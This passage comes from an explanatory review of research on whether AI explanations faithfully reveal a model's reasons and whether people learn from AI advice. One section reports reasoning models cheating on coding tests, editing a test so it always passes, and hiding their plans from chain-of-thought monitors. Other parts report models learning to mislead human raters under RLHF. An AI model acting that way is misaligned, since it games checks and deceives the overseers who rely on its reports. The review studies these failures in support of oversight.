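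Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the measurement in its clearest form. An observer, usually another language model, sees a question, the advisor's answer and an altered question. It predicts the advisor's answer to the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. Then:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

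The normalised gain is the net share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes. A negative value means the explanation misleads.

Suppose the lender asks about 100 firms, each time adding that it thinks the firm will survive, and the advisor always agrees. Without the remark, the advisor would have predicted default for 35 of them. In its explanations, the advisor attributes its answer to the remark in 28 of the 35 cases where the remark changed the answer, and wrongly does so in 5 of the other 65. The observer has to predict what the advisor would say without the remark.

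| What the observer sees | Right when the remark changed the answer | Right when it did not | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (predicts no change) | 0 of 35 | 65 of 65 | 65 |
| Answer and explanation | 28 of 35 | 60 of 65 | 88 |

The gain is 23 points, and the normalised gain is 23/35, or about 66%. If the explanations had listed only true facts about each firm, the observer's predictions would not have changed and the gain would have been zero.

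Altering the question also limits answer leakage, as it does with student models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deals with this risk by using only explanations that list parts of the input.

The result depends heavily on how the question changes. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer would not mention that.

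Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests that rely on a single run for this reason. To estimate the effect of this randomness, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal observer who knows each model's most likely answer to every question. For the open model Qwen3-32B, that observer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, while the real observers reached 36%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the real observers' shortfall from 100%.

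### Training a model to disclose planted hints

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this measurement into a reward. They applied it to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Their method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, a program adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the altered question is the same one without the hint. In the other, a language model writes a more general variation, for instance by asking about a different substance or changing "most" to "least".
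2. Run the advisor on both questions.
3. Have an observer model read the original question, reasoning and answer, then predict the answer to the altered question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. A second prediction without the reasoning shows whether the reasoning helped.
4. Ask the advisor to rewrite any unfaithful reasoning until the observer predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts.
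5. Train the advisor to make the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat from step 2.

The advisor is rewarded for disclosing a hint when it changed the answer, and for not attributing the answer to the hint when it didn't. There is no penalty for following a hint.

One test question came from a woman who had eaten the donut her husband was saving for breakfast. The model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and the prompt included a hint that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, the open model gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view but justified "no" by calling the offence minor. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. An observer could now tell that the model would have said yes without the hint.

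The reported improvement on planted hints is 35 points on a measure that Hase and Potts call accuracy. It is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the observer identifies a hint that changed the answer, and how often it correctly recognizes that a hint did not. In the lender example these rates are 80% and 92%, giving about 86%. An observer who always predicts no change scores zero, even though it is right 65% of the time. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the first rate from 12% to 87%, and the observer wrongly blamed the hint in under 3% of the cases where it had not changed the answer. The advisor was therefore not just mentioning every hint it was given.

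Rewriting worked much better than asking for faithful reasoning, even when the prompt described the test. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On kinds of hint not used in training, rewriting scored 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning.

The gains were much smaller on general variations, at about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, they came from the advisor's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning, so observers who never saw the reasoning improved too. On the other two, the reasoning's own contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

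Training on hints that favour an answer also did little to improve the score on hints against one, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. For the larger open model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on favourable hints but only from 53% to 57% on unfavourable ones. Hase and Potts link this to language models' known trouble with negation. The advisor seems to have learned to report particular kinds of influence, so a developer can't assume that it will report kinds that nobody planted in training.

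### Causes that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for such influences in real conversations. They sampled a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts and had another model pick out surprising behaviour. An AI investigator then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways, usually for a dollar or two, to see which edits made the behaviour stop.

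In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that produces random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the numbers would range from 2 to 9, when the code gives 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not follow. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

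Another model, choosing shows for a story from a list of 14, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts when it was first on the list. The model gave the show's popularity as its reason, which a reader would have found sensible. But when the show was last on the list, the model picked it in only 4 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train models in two ways. In the first, the model was given its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. The training carried over to new kinds of prompt, including ones with planted hints. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the removal did change its answer and 9% of those where it did not. A much larger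 model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where its answer did change.

In the second, the models learned to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. Observers then predicted the effects of edits with and without these explanations. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. They were specific and confident but often wrong, and strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone. The models had learned to imitate the investigator's reports and received no reward for helping an observer, so the result may not apply to Hase and Potts' reward. Still, it shows that a developer who tests explanations only on a weak observer could approve ones that worsen a stronger observer's predictions.

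The yes-or-no training may not have taught the models to look inward either. A model trained on data about another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that only read the conversation. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions, and the cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered.

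### How much comes from the advisor's own reasons

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using structured records, such as the age, symptoms and test results of a patient who might have heart disease. They asked 18 models to classify 7,000 cases and explain their answers, and replaced the cases with similar real records that differed in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

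Every model's explanations made observers' predictions more accurate, by about 4 to 11 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers who read them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

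The results probably differ from those of Karvonen and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record contains a few possible reasons, while a long conversation contains hundreds. Karvonen and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, which is likely to be the hardest for a model to explain. An advisor's explanations may therefore be fairly reliable in routine cases but unreliable for its odd mistakes, where a judge most needs the real reason.

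A gain also doesn't prove that the advisor reported its own reasons. An explanation of why chest pain suggests heart disease could help an observer predict any competent model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced 88% to 95% of the originals' normalised gain. They take the difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves.

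In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger difference when models answered questions about a passage of text. Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning raised an observer's accuracy at predicting Llama-3 by 24 points, and at predicting other models by 18. A designer who wants to reward faithfulness should therefore subtract the gain that another model's explanation would have produced, because rewarding the full gain would mostly reward useful information about the task.

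People can use these explanations too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants predicted a "robot's" yes-or-no answers to altered general-knowledge questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven variations. People were more accurate with the explanations, and their written comments suggested that they were using them. Because the explanation always came second, part of the improvement could have come from seeing the question again. Model observers also improved, the weaker one by about 30 points and the stronger by about 15.

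### Making statements and behaviour agree

All these tests examine one answer at a time. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) trained models to state general rules about their own behaviour. The model describes how it handles a class of requests and, separately, responds to one of those requests. A scorer then measures how well the description fits the response. Training can use this score to change the description, the behaviour or both.

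In the simplest experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of them, it had seen only flips, never the stated bias. It produced realistic flips for these coins but answered poorly when asked for their biases. The reward for a stated bias was its log score on the model's own flips. If the model produces heads 70% of the time, claiming 50% scores an average of −0.69 per flip and claiming 70% scores −0.61. The log score therefore rewards a model for accurately predicting its own behavior, just as it rewards a weather forecaster for honest forecasts.

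After the model was trained on 40 of the coins, the fit between its stated and actual biases on 10 others rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. Training on the true biases worked about as well.

A second experiment concerned requests that a model might refuse on safety grounds. Other copies of the model, prompted to hold different ethical views, scored whether each response followed the stated rule. Training the descriptions raised a separate auditor's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to match the stated rules cut failures on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, without making the model refuse many more harmless ones.

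Changing behaviour to fit the explanation makes sense when the stated rule is good. It is riskier for an advisor, because the rules that are easiest to state and follow may give worse advice. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Knowing that rule helps an auditor, but nobody would want the model to follow it. An advisor rewarded for predictability therefore also needs a reward for accuracy.

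### How a reward for good reasoning can teach concealment

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. A developer notices that the model often writes down its plan to cheat, and deducts a point whenever a monitor finds such a plan in its reasoning. Cheating openly now earns 0 and honest work averages 0.4, but cheating without writing down the plan still earns 1. Training strengthens whichever habits earn more, so the model can learn to hide its plan without any intention to deceive.

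OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model had to make all the tests pass in a partly finished program, while GPT-4o read its reasoning for signs of cheating. Without a penalty for those signs, the model often stated its plans to cheat, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the model was penalized for them, it cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In one case, the model's reasoning discussed possible causes of a failing test, and the model then edited the test so that it would always pass.

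The monitor in the penalty experiment was given only the reasoning. A monitor that also had the edits would have caught some of this, but actions get harder to check as the work becomes more complex. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning, and to be very careful even with light pressure.

Hase and Potts also reward visible reasoning, but in their method the model loses reward for leaving out a hint that changed its answer, because the omission makes the observer's prediction wrong. This incentive covers only the influences the developer tests. It could also disappear if another part of training penalized the model for following hints, since disclosing one would then lower its reward. Hase and Potts did not combine their method with rewards for correct answers, so they did not test how competing rewards would affect it.

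Developers can apply this pressure by accident. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the reward code for Anthropic's Claude Mythos could read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases. Anthropic was unsure how much this mattered but acknowledged that it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers begin their training with reasoning from such a model. It adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models does not rely much on reading their reasoning.

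Evidence from later models is suggestive at most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats frontier models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. If a model can control its reasoning, there is one less reason to think it couldn't hide something, though it may not do so in ordinary use.

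Developers can at least track the problem. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning.

### Rewarding only a separate explanation

Developers can avoid the pressure by leaving the private reasoning out of the reward and rewarding only a separate explanation written for the reader. OpenAI suggests that a second model could summarise the reasoning for users, which would keep the original reasoning available for monitoring. Kirchner and colleagues' idea of a separate translator, described earlier, divides the work in the same way. Developers can then reward the explanation for being easy to check or for helping a student without affecting how the advisor reaches its answer.

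A separate explanation may, however, leave out information that the reasoning contains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that explanations written after the answer raised the observer's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 18 to 24 for step-by-step reasoning. Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions found almost no difference between the two, so the loss depends on the task. A developer could try to reduce this loss by scoring the separate explanation on how well it predicts the advisor's answers to altered questions.

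If one model writes both the reasoning and the explanation, rewarding the explanation may also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Using two models avoids this. Karvonen and colleagues took another approach with Qwen3-8B, training only its answers to follow-up questions about its behaviour and penalising it for departing from the original model in ordinary conversations. Its ordinary behaviour hardly changed. The penalty did not improve its predictions of the effects of edits, but a developer could add this kind of training to a finished model without altering the advice it gives.

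Even untouched reasoning can omit the cause of an answer. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a timeline of an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 attempts. A summary of that reasoning could be accurate and still not warn the user that the model would ignore the request.

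## Measuring what people understand and keep after the advice

To test directly whether people learn from an explanation, researchers can take the advisor away and measure how well people do the task on their own. An explanation can report the advisor's real reasons without making the reader any better at the task, and tests on student models cannot establish whether people learn from it.

Most studies of AI advice measure accuracy only while people can still see the advice, so their results combine what people understand with what the advisor supplies. In studies that later removed the AI, people who had done better with it sometimes did worse than people who had never had it.

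### A test with the advisor removed

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a procedure for AI tools that help people check claims they read online. It suits advice on any skill that people can learn. A bank training new loan officers could adapt it like this:

1. Everyone judges some loan files without help, which gives a baseline.
2. The bank randomly assigns each person to judge more files with the advisor, to judge the same files without AI but with the correct answers afterwards, or to do something unrelated for the same length of time.
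3. The advisor group judges some new files. For each file, chance decides whether the advisor is available.
4. One to two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new files without the advisor or any similar tool.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to rely on an AI may differ from those who don't. The files must be new, as in tests of student models. The delay separates lasting knowledge from what people remember only briefly. The group that practises without AI shows what the advisor group could have learned in the same time.

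Trattner defines two quantities. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the effect of earlier assistance on later unaided performance:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after using the advisor − later unaided accuracy after the comparison activity

The Tool-Removal Cost is the immediate difference that the tool makes to people who have been practising with it:

removal cost = accuracy with the advisor available − accuracy with it unavailable

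The table gives invented scores for the loan officers, as percentages of files judged correctly.

| Activity | Baseline | During the activity | Just after, advisor available | Just after, advisor unavailable | Ten days later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 60 | 85 | 86 | 64 | 63 |
| Practice without AI | 60 | 68 | – | – | 70 |
| Unrelated task | 60 | – | – | – | 60 |

A manager who saw only the scores during the activity would prefer the advisor, which leads by 17 points. Removing the advisor lowers the score by 86 − 64 = 22 points, so it still adds a lot to the officers' work. But the transfer effect is 63 − 70 = −7 points against practice and +3 against the unrelated task, so the officers learned a little from the advisor, but less than they would have learned by practising.

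This may be a good trade if the officers will always have the advisor, since 86% is better than 70%, but it is a bad one if they will sometimes work alone. If the advisor group had scored 70% after ten days, its transfer effect against practice would have been zero, a pattern Trattner calls "verification on loan". It would still have scored 10 points higher than the people who did something unrelated.

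The second random draw, in step 3, is easy to leave out. In a study that Trattner describes, 552 US adults practised checking health claims with an AI that gave its verdict first, with an AI that gave the evidence first, or from sources without AI. Afterwards, both AI groups checked four claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the verdict-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Tiredness or practice could have contributed to those drops, because the unaided claims always came last.

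A median of eight days later, 474 of these people judged 16 new claims with written evidence but no AI verdict. Seeing the evidence first had not made people detectably better at this than seeing the verdict first, and may have made them slightly worse (p = .052). The estimate was too imprecise to show that people learned equally well from the two arrangements. The 14% who did not return add to the uncertainty, because if struggling people drop out of one group more often, that group's average rises without anyone having learned more.

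### Catching errors while the advice is on screen

A loan officer who will always have the advisor still needs to notice when it is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often people reject an AI's wrong answer and choose the right one.

They began with 27 master's students, who solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. Working alone, the students were right 37.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%, and seeing an explanation as well left it at 48.8%. The students' confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they then saw the explanation.

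Two larger experiments compared kinds of support. One randomly assigned 100 students to groups of 20 for the visual puzzles, and the other did the same with 80 students and logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly in both experiments. The overall score in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall score |
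|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

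The puzzle results are weaker evidence against fluent explanations than they seem. People corrected more than twice as many errors when they saw probabilities as when they saw fluent explanations, but the differences in error correction across the kinds of support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so the errors may have been easier to spot in one group.

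On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped people follow right answers and correct wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, although they still missed more than half of its errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, whereas on a visual puzzle they must translate the words into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because the AI was often very confident in its wrong answers. The experiments used different AI systems as well as different tasks, so they cannot show which of these reasons matters most.

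Explanations that people cannot easily check tend to make them rely on an AI more, whether it is right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation.

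Training an advisor on human approval can add to the problem, as Zhu and colleagues' results suggested. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses people are likely to prefer. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the model better at questions about long texts or at programming, but it raised the rate at which people approved its wrong answers by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming ones. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

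### Losing practice by taking answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people solve problems after losing access to AI help. Adults worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so users could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

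That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers could pass this test more easily with the AI's help. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% for the AI group and 77% for the comparison group) but was still statistically significant.

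The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect who they were, though the groups had done about equally well on the starting test.

Some of the loss may reflect less effort rather than less skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people could skip problems. Those who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while the comparison group skipped 7%. If they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain half of their 12-point deficit.

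Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

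Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the AI. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% for three of these, which involved asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and from 24% to 39% for the other three. Only about 26 people had the AI, so each average comes from only a few developers, who had chosen their own approach. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores of the group without AI to encountering errors and fixing them on their own.

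Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the kind of help students received, which provides stronger evidence about its effects. Trattner reports that high-school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse when they later worked alone. A version of the chatbot designed to guide students through problems largely avoided this harm.

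People do not always perform worse when they lose access to an AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed a business problem from several documents and wrote a reply to their boss. Some had an AI assistant, which greatly improved their replies. Right afterwards, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case without the AI. People who had used it did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better.

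This follow-up was about the case they had just worked on, so it measured what they remembered, not whether they could diagnose a new case. They also had more reason to pay attention than the people solving fractions, because they could earn about $18 for good answers to the task and the follow-up. Among heavy AI users, only those who also put sustained effort into the task scored substantially higher on the follow-up.

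### Advice that people can reuse

Other experiments hold the amount of help roughly constant and vary what the advice contains. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations aimed at the mistake a person is likely to make. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional character.

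Ordinary explanations listed the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones compared that choice with another that people were likely to make. The researchers predicted the likely choice with a simple model trained on the answers of people who had worked alone. A program then identified how the two exercises differed for that character, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. For a woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, a contrastive explanation might cover why pilates suited her better than resistance training.

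People made five choices alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The table shows the results for the 628 people in the analysis. Scores for the last five choices are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help with the 14 choices | Right on the last five, unaided |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
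| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after they had made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

The 8-point advantage of predicted contrasts over ordinary explanations was statistically significant, and people were about equally accurate with either while they had the help. Predicting the alternative rather than picking it at random may also have mattered, but that difference could be due to chance.

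In this experiment, people learned more with the AI than without it, unlike in the fraction experiments. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues showed their comparison group the correct solution after every mistake, while the people without AI here could learn only by practicing the choices.

Improving people's unaided decisions did not make them better at detecting the AI's errors. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The design of the contrast may have contributed, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too.

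In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had people drive an electric car in a game and decide when to stop and how much to charge before they knew how bad the traffic would be. The study compared precise advice that gave an amount, such as a 60% charge at this stop, with broad advice that gave a general rule, such as charging enough for this stretch of road and the next.

The model explains when precise or broad advice should work better. With the advice available, a person acts well with probability α + βe, where e is the person's effort, α is the probability with no effort, and β is how much the probability rises per unit of effort. In the illustration, α is 0.5 for precise advice and 0.3 for broad, while β is 0.1 for precise and 0.6 for broad. People make more effort when it helps more, so e is 0.05 with precise advice and 0.3 with broad.

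The amount that carries over to a new situation is

(1 − δ)²α + (1 − δ)βe,

where δ runs from 0 for the same situation to 1 for a completely different one.

| Difference from the old situation (δ) | Carried over from precise advice | Carried over from broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.480 |
| 0.125 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the situation changes, a copied answer loses value faster than understanding gained through effort. Broad advice therefore becomes the better choice once the old and new situations differ by more than 0.125, but its advantage disappears when nothing from the old situation applies.

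An experiment with 400 people broadly fits this pattern. Each person's score was the fraction of the possible time saving they achieved, so 1 is perfect. People averaged 0.98 with precise advice and 0.92 with broad advice. Some of them later drove the same route without advice and with a different range of traffic delays. On that drive, those who had never seen explanations scored 0.87 if their earlier advice had been broad and 0.72 if it had been precise. On a longer, unfamiliar route, people averaged 0.86 whatever advice they had seen.

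Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also gave some people a short reason with each piece of advice. On the familiar route, this raised later unaided scores from 0.75 to 0.87 for precise advice, while scores for broad advice went from 0.89 to 0.85. The reasons also made people more likely to follow the advice. An advisor may therefore be able to give exact answers without reducing learning much, provided it explains them and later problems are fairly similar to the earlier ones. The experiment had no group that practised without advice, so it cannot show whether explained answers teach more than practice alone.

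*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics learning platform Eedi, describes a trial of advice given as questions. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered either a prepared hint or a chat with a tutor. In the chats, random assignment determined whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or the AI model LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. LearnLM was instructed to help pupils find their own mistakes.

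| Help after a mistake | Same question right on the second attempt | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by about 26 points on the repeated question but by 4.5 points on the next topic. A developer who tested pupils only on the original question would have greatly overestimated how much the chats taught them. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

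The trial also does not show what LearnLM would achieve alone. Tutors sent about three quarters of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Without those edits, some of those pupils might have given up altogether.

### Effects over months

Much of this evidence covers less than an hour. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Buçinca and colleagues all gave the unaided test in the same session as the help, so the gains and losses they found could fade or grow over time.

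Studies of longer use have weaker comparisons. Trattner describes an analysis by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) of 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Both findings are consistent with a loss of skill, but nobody assigned the AI at random, and other changes over the same period could have contributed.

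*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale, but they do not show what users can do without the AI.

### Why ratings are a poor reward

People's own ratings may be a poor guide to what they learned, although it would be much easier to ask them whether an explanation was clear or whether they now feel able to do the task. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. Enjoyment had a very weak negative correlation with learning (−0.09). People who followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions tended to report a closer connection to it, on a scale that included trust (correlation 0.22). Rewarding an advisor for these ratings would do little to train it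 to teach and could train it to encourage people to rely on it.

People who rate an AI poorly can still make good decisions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people who trusted an AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally performed better. The AI was right only half the time, so distrust was appropriate. With a more reliable AI, the same distrust might have lowered their scores.

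People sometimes give the most useful explanations the highest ratings. In both of Cohen and colleagues' larger experiments, accuracy was highest with the added information that people rated clearest. But a developer cannot tell from ratings alone when this will happen, especially after training on approval, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

Ratings can also mislead when learning takes effort. Trattner notes that practice that feels harder can still produce better results later. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the explanation felt less competent than those who saw it first, yet learned about as much. Rewarding an advisor for satisfaction would push it to remove this effort. Some of the effort may be worth removing, as the impatient pupils in the LearnLM trial suggest, but only a later test can show how much.

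### The price of training on delayed tests

Developers would struggle to use delayed human tests as the reward itself, as a rough calculation shows. Liu and colleagues paid $3.40 for a session of about 15 minutes, so a lesson and a later test would cost about $6.80 a person. Unaided scores in their second experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two styles of explanation. If 86% of people returned for the test, as in the study Trattner describes, participants' pay would total about $11,000. A longer test would reduce the noise and might lower the total.

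That pays for one comparison, but training needs a reward for every explanation. Macina and colleagues used 8,671 problems to train a tutor that learned from a student model. If an advisor wrote eight explanations for each problem and each explanation was tested on one person, paying those people would cost about $470,000. The rewards would also be very noisy. If two explanations differed by 5 points in how much they teach, testing each on one reader would identify the better one only about 54% of the time. Testing each on 20 readers would raise this to about 67%, but would cost more than $9 million. Training can average over noisy rewards, but then it needs many more explanations.

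Spending more money wouldn't remove the delay. If the advisor waited eight days for results before each of 200 updates, training would take more than four years. Running the tests in overlapping batches would shorten this, but the advisor would then learn from explanations written by an older version of itself. Each explanation of a problem also needs new readers, because people can't learn the same lesson twice. Many explanations written early in training would be confusing or wrong, and correcting them before the delayed test would change what the test measures.

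Occasional checks are affordable by comparison. A developer could train the advisor on a cheaper reward, such as a student model's progress, and run the $11,000 comparison at five points during training for about $57,000. The developer could also train a model to predict people's delayed scores and use its predictions as the reward. The advisor could learn to exploit that model's errors, so the developer would still need new human tests to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

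## Combining the rewards and detecting when they fail

Training an advisor on several easily computed rewards at once causes new problems because the advisor can give up a little of one reward to earn more of another. It can also increase people's measured improvement without helping them, for instance by making them do worse on the first test.

### An illustration: advice on grant applications

The figures in this example design are invented. A foundation receives 2,000 applications a year and funds 500 of them. A year later, 400 of the funded projects have clearly met or clearly missed their main goal. The other 1,600 applications never get a clear result, mostly because the foundation refused them. Records from the previous five years contain 2,000 clear results. An AI advisor will predict whether each project would meet its goal and give its reasons to the staff member who decides.

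The foundation wants staff to form accurate beliefs about each application and to reject the advisor's mistakes. Staff will always have the advisor, so the foundation does not aim to teach them to work alone. They still need enough skill to notice bad advice, and the foundation tests that skill but does not count it in the advisor's reward.

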